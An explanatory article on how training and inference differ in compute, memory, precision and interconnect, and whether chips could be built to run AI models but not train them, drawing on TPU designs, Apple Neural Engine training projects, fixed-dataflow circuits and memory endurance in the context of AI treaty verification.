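# Hardware Differences Between Training and Inference, and Which Could Keep a Chip from Training

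## What a chip does when it trains a model and when it runs one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the result depends on a large set of numbers inside the network, called weights. Training means using data to compute changes to the weights and then applying them. Inference means running the network with its weights fixed to get outputs, as chips do when they compute a chatbot's answer to a question. The two main kinds of training are pre-training, which builds a model from random weights, and fine-tuning, which alters an existing model.

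Much of the AI industry trains models and runs them (inference) on the same hardware, chips such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). These chips do hundreds of trillions of operations a second and keep their working data in stacks of fast memory beside the processor (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM). Because training demands more of the hardware than inference does, some researchers who work on AI treaties have wondered whether a chip or cluster could serve models to users but be useless, or at least prohibitively expensive, for training new ones. The answer depends on what training and inference each require of the hardware.

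### The example model

Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is a convenient size for worked examples. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and it processes text as tokens, which are pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. Each token becomes a list of 8,192 numbers (a length called the hidden width), which passes through 80 layers. Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. The attention part has 64 heads, which detect different connections between tokens and share 8 key-value heads. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all of each layer's weights for every token, whereas many other models use only a fraction of theirs.

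*Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, counts about 70 billion weights in LLaMA 3 70B: 56.3 billion in the feedforward parts, 12 billion in attention and 2.1 billion for converting tokens to numbers and back. At two bytes each, the weights take 140 GB. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, so even running the model at that precision takes more than one H100.

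### One training step

A training step starts with a batch of text, around 4 million tokens for this model. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through all 80 layers, and at every position the model gives a probability to each possible next token. The error, called the loss, is a single number that is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next in the text.

The backward pass then starts from the error and works through the layers from last to first to compute the gradient. The gradient is, for each weight, how much the error changes when that weight changes slightly. This requires the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chips must either keep them in memory or compute them again.

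The optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights. The usual optimizers keep running averages of past gradients for every weight (the optimizer state) and use them to set how far each weight moves, rather than simply subtracting the gradient. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many processors, divides training on a single processor into a forward pass, a backward pass, and an optimizer step.

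Large training runs also require chips to synchronize. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s to train its biggest model, which has 405 billion weights. One configuration had 128 groups of 128 chips, and each group ran the whole model on its own share of a 16-million-token batch. Because the groups processed different text, they finished the backward pass with different gradients. If each group had updated its weights from its own gradient alone, there would soon have been 128 different models, so after every step Meta's system combined the gradients and applied the same update in every group.

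Then the next batch comes in. Training on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number used to train Llama 3, takes 3.75 million steps at 4 million tokens a step.

### One request

Inference on a language model has two phases, which place quite different demands on the chips. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the tokens in the user's prompt at once. This is much like the forward pass in training, except that the chips don't have to keep anything in memory for a backward pass. In the second, called decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chips cannot compute them all at once.

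During decoding, the KV cache saves the chips from running the whole text so far through the model again for every new token. In each attention layer, a token gets a key and a value, which are lists of numbers used to process later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they never change once computed. The chips store them and, at each decoding step, run only the newest token through the model. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, this makes the work in the feedforward parts grow in proportion to n rather than n squared for an answer of n tokens.

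The cache takes a lot of memory. For the 70-billion-weight model, it holds 2 × 8 × 128 × 80 numbers per token, or about 164,000, because each of the 80 layers has 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes a number, a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 2.7 GB. If Meta had given each of the 64 attention heads its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large.

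Decoding also leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. How To Scale Your Model gives 16 of Google's TPU v5e chips as the smallest practical group for serving this model at two bytes per weight. To produce one token for one user, those chips must read all 140 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 11 milliseconds at their rated speed. The multiplications would take about 0.04 milliseconds. Operators therefore serve many users in one batch, so that each reading of the weights yields many tokens. On this chip, arithmetic becomes the limit for the main matrix multiplications at about 240 simultaneous requests. Each request needs its own KV cache, so operators often run out of memory first.

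Prefill doesn't have this problem, because a long prompt supplies thousands of tokens each time the chip reads the weights, as a training batch does. A chip that processes long prompts quickly therefore has the arithmetic speed that training needs. A designer could remove arithmetic units from a chip meant only for decoding, but other chips would still have to handle prefill.

### Counting the operations

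The standard estimate for training is 6ND operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For inference, it is 2N operations per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in *How To Scale Your Model*, derives these estimates using a single weight matrix, W. X holds the activations that enter W, one row per token, and L is the error.

- The forward pass computes Y = XW. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations per weight per token.
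- The backward pass computes the gradient of the weights, ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y), which the optimizer will use. This is a matrix multiplication of the same size: 2 more operations.
- It also computes the gradient of the inputs, ∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ, which the layer before needs in order to do its own share of the backward pass. That is again 2.

So the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, and processing a token takes three times as much compute in training as in inference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) used the same factor of three to estimate the compute needed to train GPT-3, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still assumes the two-to-one ratio between the passes.

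The estimate omits the work of comparing tokens with one another in attention. That work grows with the length of the text, but for a model of this width and typical proportions, it equals the rest of the computation only at around 64,000 tokens. The estimate also omits the optimizer, which matters even less because it does a handful of operations per weight per step, while the two passes do 24 million (6 for each of 4 million tokens).

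The example model needs about 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations per training token and 1.4 × 10¹¹ per inference token. Pre-training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *How To Scale Your Model* estimates 44 days for this run on a full pod of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, assuming they reach 40% of their peak speed. That works out to about one training step a second.

A factor of three is a small difference. All three multiplications are the same kind of operation, so hardware that does the first one well has the arithmetic units for the other two. The total number of operations doesn't distinguish training from inference either. Producing 45 trillion tokens for users takes as many operations as the whole pre-training run, and a company with a popular model may need about as many chips to serve it.

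The larger differences are in weight storage, memory, arithmetic precision and links between chips. Training changes the weights at every step, so the chip must be able to rewrite them. A chip that only ran one model could have its weights built in permanently. Training also needs memory for activations, gradients and optimizer state, none of which inference has to keep, and arithmetic precise enough that very small weight changes are not lost to rounding. Finally, it needs fast links among large numbers of chips because the groups must combine their gradients, whereas inference can process different users' requests independently.

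### Why anyone wants a chip that cannot train

Most of the interest in inference-only chips comes from people who design international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways for a country to show that its data centers are not carrying out a large training run. It can show that the hardware is incapable of one, or that capable hardware is busy with something else. The second way means letting outsiders see logs of every job, sections of work rerun on a computer that both sides trust, and perhaps the code itself, which a government may guard closely. Incapable hardware would need far less monitoring, and inference-only chips are one of the options the paper lists. Switching the chips off would also work, but then nobody could use them.

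In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², while leaving existing AI systems in use. Pre-training the example model would take about six times as many operations as the ban allows. Running it would be allowed, so monitoring chips under the treaty starts with telling inference from training, which is where inference-only hardware would fit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) relies on the same distinction, but adds that if a model can itself do forbidden research, someone has to check what it is being asked to do, even on chips that only run it. Inference-only hardware would not stop a model from doing such research, nor would it address the substantial danger that Scher and Thiergart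 expect from running and adapting existing models.

The other motive is to share computing power without sharing the means to build models. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one incentive to join their agreement. US export controls face a similar problem because they restrict advanced chips by performance, which is useful for both training and running models. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls themselves give the seller no way to verify what a buyer does with a chip after the sale. This would be less of a concern if the chip could run models but not train them.

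In either case, the people with the strongest reason to defeat the restriction may have the chips in their own buildings for years, along with a state's engineers and budget. Withstanding their efforts is much harder than stopping today's training software from running.

### How to judge a barrier

A useful measure of any restriction is its chip-hour multiplier, which is the number of chip-hours a training run needs under the restriction divided by the number it needs without it. Both runs must produce equally good models, and the restricted run must use the permitted method that needs the fewest chip-hours, even if developers don't use that method today. Without restrictions, the example model takes about 9.5 million chip-hours to train, or 44 days on one pod. A multiplier of 1.2 would stretch that to 53 days. A multiplier of 10 would stretch it to well over a year, or require ten pods to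 finish in 44 days, and a multiplier of 100 would stretch it to about twelve years on one pod.

How large must the multiplier be to keep a developer from training? Scher and Thiergart suppose that an operator could disguise training as inference by making it around 20% less efficient, and they judge that the states they have in mind could afford the extra expense. Ansari reports that the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months. If that pace held, a multiplier of 2 would set a developer back by about six months of growth, and a multiplier of 10 by about twenty months. Such delays are substantial but would hardly prohibit training, and better training methods would keep reducing the computation needed.

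The multiplier lasts only as long as the restriction does, so it matters how hard the restriction is to remove. If the limit is in ordinary software, one programmer can remove it and copy the change to every chip. Firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's controllers, is harder to change because manufacturers usually lock it with cryptographic signatures, but defeating the lock once may still make it possible to remove the limit from a whole product line. Physically altering chips takes work on each one and may leave marks, and making new silicon requires a chip factory. A durable barrier is a limit that can be removed only by physical alteration or new silicon.

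Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms shows why the level matters. Chips such as the H100 already have counters that record how many operations they perform, and adapting these would be the cheapest way to meter computing. But Ansari rates this approach the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters are accessible through firmware and were designed for debugging. A separate guard processor inside a sealed enclosure would be easier to harden. For treaties, Ansari argues for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, as nuclear safeguards do, rather than unbreakable hardware. That standard assumes inspectors will check the hardware, and a country selling chips abroad may not have any.

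A restriction can also burden people who only want to run models. It might slow the reading of long prompts, reduce the number of users a chip can serve at once, or tie the chip to a model that will soon be out of date. Scher and Thiergart note that a tight cap on bandwidth between groups of chips could allow text but rule out images and video. Like the multiplier, these losses can be expressed as the extra chip-hours needed for the same service. If a limit makes training take five times as many chip-hours and legitimate inference four times as many, it hinders training only slightly more than inference, and few operators would accept it unless forced to.

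## Running the backward pass on chips sold for inference

A chip that multiplies matrices quickly can do most of the backward pass. For a layer that computes Y = XW, the main work is the two further multiplications from the operation count above. With dY, dX and dW as short names for the gradients of the error with respect to Y, X and W, they are:

dX = dY·Wᵀ

dW = Xᵀ·dY

The raised T stands for a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. It appears because each of the three multiplications sums over a different index. Output j for token t is yₜⱼ = Σᵢ xₜᵢwᵢⱼ, a sum over the layer's inputs. The weight wᵢⱼ affects the error through output j of every token, each time in proportion to that token's input xₜᵢ, so its gradient is a sum over tokens, Σₜ xₜᵢdyₜⱼ. The input xₜᵢ affects the error through all of token t's outputs, so its gradient is a sum over outputs, Σⱼ dyₜⱼwᵢⱼ.

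### What a chip needs for the backward pass

First, the chip must be able to multiply two matrices that both change while it runs. W changes after every training step, and the product Xᵀ·dY contains no stored weights, only numbers that the chip computed moments earlier. Transformer inference already requires this kind of multiplication. In attention, the chip compares each token's query (a list of numbers, like the key and the value) with the keys of earlier tokens, then uses the results to combine their values. Queries, keys and values all depend on the user's text, so the chip can't treat any of them as constants. The comparison, Q·Kᵀ, also includes a transpose.

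A chip without a circuit for transposing matrices can reorder the numbers in memory or keep a second copy of the weights. Either option adds a little overhead. Reordering a matrix takes work proportional to its size, while multiplying by it takes work proportional to its size times the number of tokens, and a training batch has thousands of tokens per chip.

The chip must also let software read the intermediate results, because the backward pass needs X to compute dW after the forward pass has moved on to later layers. Inference software often merges several operations into one and discards the results in between, so a programmer who wants to train has to split the operations up again or make the chip write those results out.

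The rest of the backward pass consists of derivatives of simpler functions. Softmax, for example, turns a row of attention scores S into proportions P that add up to 1. Its backward pass is dS = P∘(dP − r), where ∘ multiplies matching entries and r is the sum of P∘dP along each row. The chip already uses multiplication, subtraction and row sums in the forward pass. Adam, a common optimizer, also takes a square root and a division for each weight, and the chip already uses both operations for normalization in every transformer layer during inference.

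A chip that can run a transformer can probably also compute the model's gradients, unless something stops software from running the same operations in a different order.

### The first TPU and its successor

Google's first TPU was unsuitable for training because it calculated with 8-bit integers. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, which is often enough for the weights of a finished model but far too few for gradients, whose sizes vary enormously. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes the TPU as an inference chip that Google had used in its data centers since 2015. It had 65,536 8-bit multipliers, 28 MiB of on-chip memory and a peak speed of 92 trillion operations a second. On Google's workloads, it was on average about 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of its day.

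Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, list what made training harder for Google's designers:

- more computation, including transposes and derivatives
- more memory, because the chip has to keep data for the backward pass
- number formats with a wider range than 8-bit integers
- more programmability, because users experiment with models and optimizers
- harder parallelization, because many chips have to work on one job

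According to *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), a single chip can't finish the training runs people care about in a reasonable time, so a designer of training hardware has to plan a supercomputer.

TPU v2, which Google deployed in 2017, met these needs. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*. Its matrix units multiplied numbers in BF16, a new 16-bit floating-point format that trades precision for range, and summed the products in 32 bits. Other circuits handled transposes and sums along rows. HBM replaced the ordinary memory that had been a bottleneck in the first TPU, and supplied data 30 times as fast. Each chip had four links, which connected 256 chips into a pod. *Tricking AI chips into Simulating the Human Brain* (2023) calls the first TPU unfit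 for training and attributes TPU v2's ability to train mainly to the new number format and a vector unit, which handles operations other than matrix multiplication.

The new chip had a peak of 46 trillion operations a second, against 92 trillion for the old one. *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that both chips have just one or two large cores and do the heavy computation in two-dimensional arrays.

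In 2017, a designer could have kept a chip from training by leaving out the features TPU v2 added. That is much harder now, because language models need most of them for inference. Decoding reads all the weights for every batch of new tokens, so it needs HBM. Many models don't fit on one chip, so serving them needs fast links. Softmax and normalization need something like a vector unit. Wider number formats are useful too. Google made separate fourth-generation chips for inference and training but kept the same floating-point formats in both because this helped accuracy, according to TechInsights' *Google Discloses TPUv4 Details*. The main difference was that the inference chip had one core instead of two, so that air could cool it.

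### Google's 2026 pair

In April 2026 Google announced TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. The figures in the table come from Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* and Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. FP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format, and SRAM is the small, very fast memory on the chip.

| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
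|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 compute, operations a second | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM speed | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip SRAM | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 19.2 Tb/s (calculated) | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Network layout | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Largest pod | 9,600 chips | 1,024 active chips |

Vahdat says only that TPU 8t has double the link bandwidth of Ironwood, the previous generation. Jouppi and colleagues report that Ironwood has six links of 100 GB/s in each direction, or 9.6 terabits a second counting both directions. TPU 8t would therefore have 19.2 terabits a second, the same as the inference chip.

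The inference chip has a third more HBM, which is about a third faster, and three times as much SRAM. It has only a fifth less arithmetic throughput. Google's presenters at the 2026 Hot Chips conference explained that inference needs more HBM per unit of computing, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). None of these differences makes the chip worse at computing gradients, and the extra memory is useful for training.

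The networks differ more. In a 3D torus, each chip connects to six neighbors, which suits the regular traffic of training. Boardfly connects small groups of chips in a hierarchy so that messages pass through fewer chips. In a network of 1,024 chips, the longest path is 7 steps with Boardfly, compared with 16 in a torus. Google chose this layout because shorter paths make answers faster, especially for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized parts of the model that may be on different chips.

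Google removed one circuit with a training function from its inference chip, TPU 8i. Its training TPUs have SparseCores, small processors that Google first designed to train the huge lookup tables in recommendation systems. During the backward pass, one part of a SparseCore writes updated weights to memory. TPU 8i replaces the SparseCores with a circuit that adds up and synchronizes results from many chips during decoding. A language model doesn't need SparseCores, since its lookup tables are a small part of its weights. A cluster also adds up numbers from many chips when it combines gradients, although Google designed the new circuit for inference.

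If arithmetic is the limit and software uses both chips equally well, training takes 12.6/10.1, or about 1.25, times as many chip-hours on TPU 8i as on TPU 8t. At the pace Ansari reports, a factor of 1.25 equals about two months of growth. One pod of TPU 8i might be enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit. If the chip runs 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of its FP4 speed and reaches 40% of its 16-bit peak, a pod of 1,024 chips would pre-train the 70-billion-weight example model in about 70 days, using six times the operations that the treaty would allow.

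These estimates leave out network slowdowns, and Google hasn't published a comparison of training on the two chips. But Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads" and that both support JAX and PyTorch. These standard tools for writing neural networks derive the backward pass automatically from the forward pass. Google separated the chips to save money and power, and had no reason to make the inference chip bad at training.

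### Apple's Neural Engine

Every recent iPhone, iPad and Mac contains a Neural Engine, a low-power processor for running neural networks. Apple lets developers use it only through a software library called CoreML, which doesn't let them compute gradients on the engine. CoreML also controls whether a model runs on the engine, the graphics processor or the general-purpose processor (CPU). In 2026, three independent projects bypassed CoreML and trained small networks on the engine using Apple's undocumented private interfaces.

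The first came from a developer known as maderix, whose *ANE Training* reports training two transformers on Apple's M4 chip. One had 109 million weights and took 91 milliseconds per step, and the other had 596 million and took 412 milliseconds. The chip's Neural Engine reached only about 5 to 9% of its peak speed. It did the forward pass and computed dX, while the CPU computed dW, the error, the normalization steps and the optimizer's updates. Since dW accounts for a third of the multiplications in training, the CPU did a lot of the work.

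Kumaresan (2026) built Orion, a more complete system based on maderix's work, and used it to train a transformer with 110 million weights for 1,000 steps in 22 minutes. Orion divides the work similarly, leaving dW and the optimizer to the CPU. The CPU also looks up the numbers that represent each token. Apple's compiler, which translates a network into instructions for the engine, rejects a layer with 32,000 outputs, so the CPU handles the final layer's backward pass too.

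The hardest obstacle was that Apple's compiler builds a model's weights into the compiled program as constants. This suits inference, where the weights never change, but training changes them at every step, so Orion's first version had to recompile 60 pieces of the network each time. Compiling took 4.2 seconds of a 5.1-second step. The compiler also stopped working after about 119 compilations, so Orion had to restart itself after every step.

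Both projects found ways around this. In maderix's version, the weights reach the engine as input along with the activations, so the program stays the same when the weights change. Kumaresan kept the weights as constants but found a way to replace them inside programs that were already compiled. The replacement took 0.49 seconds and cut the whole step to 1.35 seconds. Treating the weights as constants was a convention of the compiler rather than a limit of the hardware, since the engine reads its weights from memory like other data. On a chip with weights fixed in its circuits, the limit would be in the hardware.

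Kumaresan also found a use for changeable weights in ordinary inference. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task while the main weights stay fixed. Orion's compiler can treat adapters as inputs, so a user can switch tasks without recompiling the model. A company that serves many customers, each with their own adapter, would want the same feature. If a chip designer removed it to hinder training, these customers would lose it too.

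The other obstacles mostly took up the programmers' time. Apple's software silently ignored the setting that stops a token from using later tokens, so both projects had to run that part of attention separately. Kumaresan lists 20 such restrictions, 14 of them previously unknown. Some gradients were too small for the engine's 16-bit numbers, and maderix fixed this by scaling up the error. Kumaresan built on an earlier project in which training failed after one step, and he traced the failure to three bugs.

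*ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) moved the rest of the training step onto the engine. It writes the backward pass and the optimizer's update as ordinary operations that Apple's compiler accepts, and it keeps the optimizer state in the engine's buffers between steps. Bryngelson used it to train a convolutional network, an older design for images, to sort small pictures into ten classes. The network got 71.2% of the test pictures right, against 72.9% for a network with the same layers trained in PyTorch. The gradients of the main layers that Bryngelson compared also matched PyTorch's almost exactly.

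This is better evidence of correct training than Orion's results. Orion's faster run lowered the error from 12.3 to 8.9. If Orion measures error in the usual way, a model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would have an error of about 10.4, so the trained model was only a little better than one that had learned nothing. The slower version reached 6.2 after the same number of steps. Kumaresan attributes the difference to the order of the training examples but doesn't report a test of this. He says that the system is mechanically stable and that a useful model would take many more steps.

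These engines are impractical for training a leading model. One of them can do about 19 trillion operations a second, so even at full speed it would need more than 10,000 years to pre-train the example model. The low utilization is a poor guide to what the hardware allows, because hobbyists and single researchers wrote the software and much of the arithmetic ran outside the engine. The projects do show that Apple's restriction was in the software. maderix, who calls the project a "weekend research hack", did much of the groundwork with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The code for all three projects is public, so others don't have to repeat the work.

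Apple could make the private interfaces harder to reach. Its system software already compiles and signs every program that ANEForge runs, and it could refuse to sign those that run a backward pass. It would need a way to tell them from programs that run a forward pass made up of the same operations.

### The proposal for inference-only chips

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as "medium" and expect development to take one to four years. They cite Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia, and Sohu (a chip for running transformers) as examples of chips specialized for inference. They say some of these could probably train without much extra effort, so a chip would have to be deliberately inefficient at training to count as evidence under a treaty.

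Their example of a chip that fails this test is Inferentia. In a blog post, Rand (2023) explains how to train on its second generation, Inferentia2, and presents this as a way to save money. He points out that Inferentia2 uses the same type of core as Trainium, the chip Amazon sells for training. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists other features that would help with training: support for 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, and links that carry data between chips at 192 GB/s. AWS otherwise offers this type of link only with its more expensive training machines, but included it with Inferentia2 so that customers could run models too large for one chip.

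Amazon probably shares a core between two products because designing a core and writing a compiler for it are expensive. A manufacturer would have to give up some of these savings to make a chip that can't train, and buyers would gain nothing unless a treaty or an export rule rewarded them for buying it.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about chips that run operations in a fixed order. They suggest that this may already limit some existing chips enough to keep them from training, though they don't say which chips, and they warn that a state would work hard to get around the limits.

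### Fixed schedules and fixed circuits

An inflexible order of operations can come from the compiler or from the circuits. In static scheduling, the compiler decides before the program starts what each part of the chip will do and when, and the chip follows this plan regardless of the data. In a fixed-dataflow chip, as the term is used here, the order is built into the circuits, so data can move between units only along the paths the designer provided.

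Static scheduling doesn't prevent training, because a training step is as predictable as a forward pass. The chip does the same multiplications in the same order for every batch, with different numbers. Apple's engine can't choose its next operation based on the data, yet ANEForge ran whole training steps on it. Google's training TPUs also depend on a compiler that plans operations and memory transfers in advance. A supplier could refuse to provide a compiler that schedules backward passes, but someone else could write one, as the Apple projects more or less did.

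Fixed circuits could be a stronger barrier, depending on their design. A chip that can only multiply an input matrix by stored weights and return the result can still run the backward pass, because it multiplies gradients the same way as any other numbers. To get dX, an operator loads Wᵀ as the weights and sends in dY. To get dW, the operator loads dY as the weights and sends in Xᵀ.

This trick requires constantly loading new "weights", which might be slow. In the example model, a large feedforward matrix has 8,192 inputs, so each number in dY would take part in 8,192 multiplications and as many additions before the chip had to replace it. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to load about 61 billion numbers a second, or 122 GB/s at two bytes each. TPU 8i reads its HBM about 70 times faster than that. The trick would therefore slow a chip very little if it can treat any part of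 its HBM as weights, but a great deal if it loads weights through a low-bandwidth connection.

The designer could rule out the backward pass by joining all the layers together, so that software could only send in tokens and receive probabilities for the next one. Software could not then insert dY in the middle of the network or read out X. If the chip allowed the weights to change, the operator could still try different weights and compare the outputs.

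Such a chip's circuits would fix the number of layers, their width and the type of attention, so a model that changed any of these might not run. This would limit ordinary users, perhaps severely. Jouppi and colleagues write that an AI chip takes two to three years to design, make and deploy, and they assume a working life of six years in their carbon estimates. Designers would therefore have to choose a model design that people would still want to run eight or nine years later.

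Google's history suggests how risky that is. In 2016, simple networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of the neural network work on its TPUs. Recurrent networks, which used to be common for language, have since practically disappeared. Transformers went from nothing to 21% within 15 months of the paper that introduced them. Google's TPUs could handle these changes because they were flexible. One lesson behind Google's fourth-generation inference chip is that designers should allow for the growing variety of operations in neural networks (InfoQ, 2022).

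The risk may be smaller today. Transformers made up about 60% of Google's workload in 2022 and 74% in 2026, so a chip that runs only transformers would suit most current demand. But transformers keep changing. Mixture-of-experts models were one reason Google gave TPU 8i a new network layout, and a chip with fixed paths for a dense model like Llama 3 70B could not run them. Scher and Thiergart count inference-only chips among the measures that depend heavily on the current way of building AI. A designer could allow for variation by letting software set the order of the layers or read out intermediate results, but an operator needs the same flexibility to run the backward pass.

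## Weights that cannot be rewritten

On Apple's Neural Engine, only the compiler kept the weights fixed, and programmers found ways around it. If a designer built the weights into the circuits instead, no software could change them. A weaker option is to store them in memory that wears out after a certain number of writes.

### How each kind of memory holds a weight

The most permanent way to store a weight is to set it when the factory makes the chip. Factories build chips in layers by projecting light through patterned plates called masks. In mask ROM (read-only memory), the pattern of one layer encodes the data. *Two dies in one package* (2021), a teardown of an old ROM chip, shows individual bits. Where the designers wanted a 1, the factory left a thin spot in an insulating layer, and the metal above it formed a working transistor. Elsewhere the insulator is too thick for the metal to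 have any effect. No electrical signal can change the insulator's thickness, so software can't change the data. Designers can also store the data in the wiring by choosing which points each wire connects.

One-time-programmable memory is blank when it leaves the factory. To store a bit, the owner melts a tiny fuse with a strong current or breaks through a thin insulator with a high voltage. Neither change can be undone, but the owner can still program any untouched bits. Chips usually store only small items this way, such as serial numbers and cryptographic keys, whereas the 70-billion-weight example model would need more than a trillion bits.

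Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores data as electric charge on a piece of conductor inside each transistor, as *Neuromorphic Spintronics* (2024) describes. Insulation around the conductor keeps the charge in place when the power is off. Writing and erasing force electrons through that insulation, which gradually damages it.

Resistive and phase-change memory store data as high or low electrical resistance. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (Neuner, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) explains how both work. In a common type of resistive memory, a voltage moves oxygen vacancies (places where an oxygen atom is missing) until they form a conducting path through an insulator, and the opposite voltage breaks the path. The material in a phase-change cell conducts well when its atoms form crystals. A short, hot pulse melts the material, which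 then cools too fast to crystallize. A longer, milder pulse lets the crystals grow back.

Both memories wear out because each write moves atoms. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) contrasts them with magnetic memory, which flips the direction of a magnetic layer and in principle never wears out. Rewriting causes almost no wear in SRAM or HBM. SRAM uses a small loop of transistors that settles into one of two states. HBM is a stack of DRAM, which stores charge on capacitors and moves it through a transistor instead of forcing it through an insulator.

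The limits in the table come from Neuner and colleagues, *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025) and, for flash, *SlipStream* (2026). The last column shows each limit divided by a million, the number of times each cell is rewritten in a million-step training run that rewrites every cell at each step.

| Memory | Writes before a cell wears out | Million-step runs it survives |
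|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM or fixed wiring | none after manufacture | 0 |
| One-time-programmable | 1 | 0 |
| Flash | 10⁴ to 10⁵ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Resistive | 10⁵ to 10¹² | 0.1 to 1 million |
| Phase-change | 10⁷ to 10¹² | 10 to 1 million |
| Magnetic | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 1 million to 1 billion |
| DRAM, including HBM | about 10¹⁶ | 10 billion |
| SRAM | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ | 10 billion to 1 trillion |

### Could training wear out the memory?

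A reasonable range for a pre-training run is 100,000 to 1 million steps. The example model's 3.75 million steps would fall to about 940,000 with the larger batches that Meta used for its biggest model. By this simple count, flash might just last through the shortest runs but would fail early in a long one. Phase-change memory would last through at least a few runs of any of these lengths.

Published limits on how many times a resistive memory cell can be rewritten differ by a factor of ten million, so whether wear would keep a chip from training depends on whose cells the designer uses. The *Roadmap* considers more than a million cycles realistic, based on good statistical evidence. *PANTHER* (2019), a design for a training chip built from resistive memory, assumes a billion. It also assumes that a typical update changes a cell's conductance by only 5%, so 20 updates use up one cycle. After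 halving the total to allow for failed training runs, it estimates that a chip could train 1,000 image models a year for about six years, at roughly 1.6 million steps per model. With cells that last a million cycles, the same calculation gives six models in total.

Flash is the most interesting case because memory manufacturers have proposed a version of it for inference, high-bandwidth flash (HBF), which replaces the DRAM in an HBM stack. According to *SlipStream*, HBF holds 16 times as much data and reads at a similar speed, but writes 100 to 1,000 times more slowly. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recommends it for data that rarely change, such as the weights of a model in use. If chips came with HBF anyway, its wear might hinder training at no extra cost to the manufacturer.

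This is less effective than the simple count suggests, because the count assumes that new weights always go into the same cells. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) explains that HBF instead writes updated data to a new place and erases the old data later, a whole block at a time. Suppose 16 chips share a copy of the example model, so that each holds 8.75 GB of weights, and each chip has one 512 GB stack of HBF. The stack has room for 58 versions of the weights, so each cell needs a new write only once every 58 steps, or about 64,000 times over 3.75 million steps. Flash that lasts 100,000 cycles would survive the run, but flash that lasts 10,000 would not.

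Slow writes aren't much of an obstacle either. *FlashAccel* (2026) describes an HBF design that can write 246 GB a second. Writing 8.75 GB would take about 0.04 seconds, which adds 4% to a one-second training step.

Honest users may also push manufacturers to make HBF last longer. *Challenges and Research Directions* considers HBF infeasible for the KV cache, which changes with every token, but *FlashAccel* proposes to store it there. In *FlashAccel*'s busiest configuration, each processor writes 988 MB of KV cache a second, or 31 million GB over a year of constant use. In the example with 16 chips, pre-training would write 33 million GB to each chip, so flash that can withstand several years of these KV cache writes can also survive a pre-training run.

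Designers have ways to get that endurance. *FlashAccel* cites measurements in which flash lasted up to 50 times as many cycles when it had to keep data for three days instead of three years. Weights in training need to last only until the next step. *Characterizing High Bandwidth Flash for LLM Serving* (2026) finds that a designer can trade some of HBF's capacity for endurance with little loss of performance. Wear is therefore a poor basis for a treaty, because a manufacturer could remove the limit while improving an ordinary product.

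### Keeping the changing weights somewhere else

An operator could also leave the original weights in flash, train a copy in ordinary memory, and write the result back once a day or at the end. Chips with HBF still have HBM, so this is easy if there's enough ordinary memory. *SlipStream* moves the weights to flash to free the HBM for KV caches, but an operator who wanted to train could use that space for weights instead.

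The designer could respond by cutting the HBM, but this would hurt inference, which needs the memory for KV caches. In the example model, the KV caches of 52 conversations of 8,192 tokens each take up as much memory as all the weights. A system that serves more conversations than this at once therefore has room for a full set of rewritable weights. Training also needs memory for other data, but an operator can spread that data over many chips.

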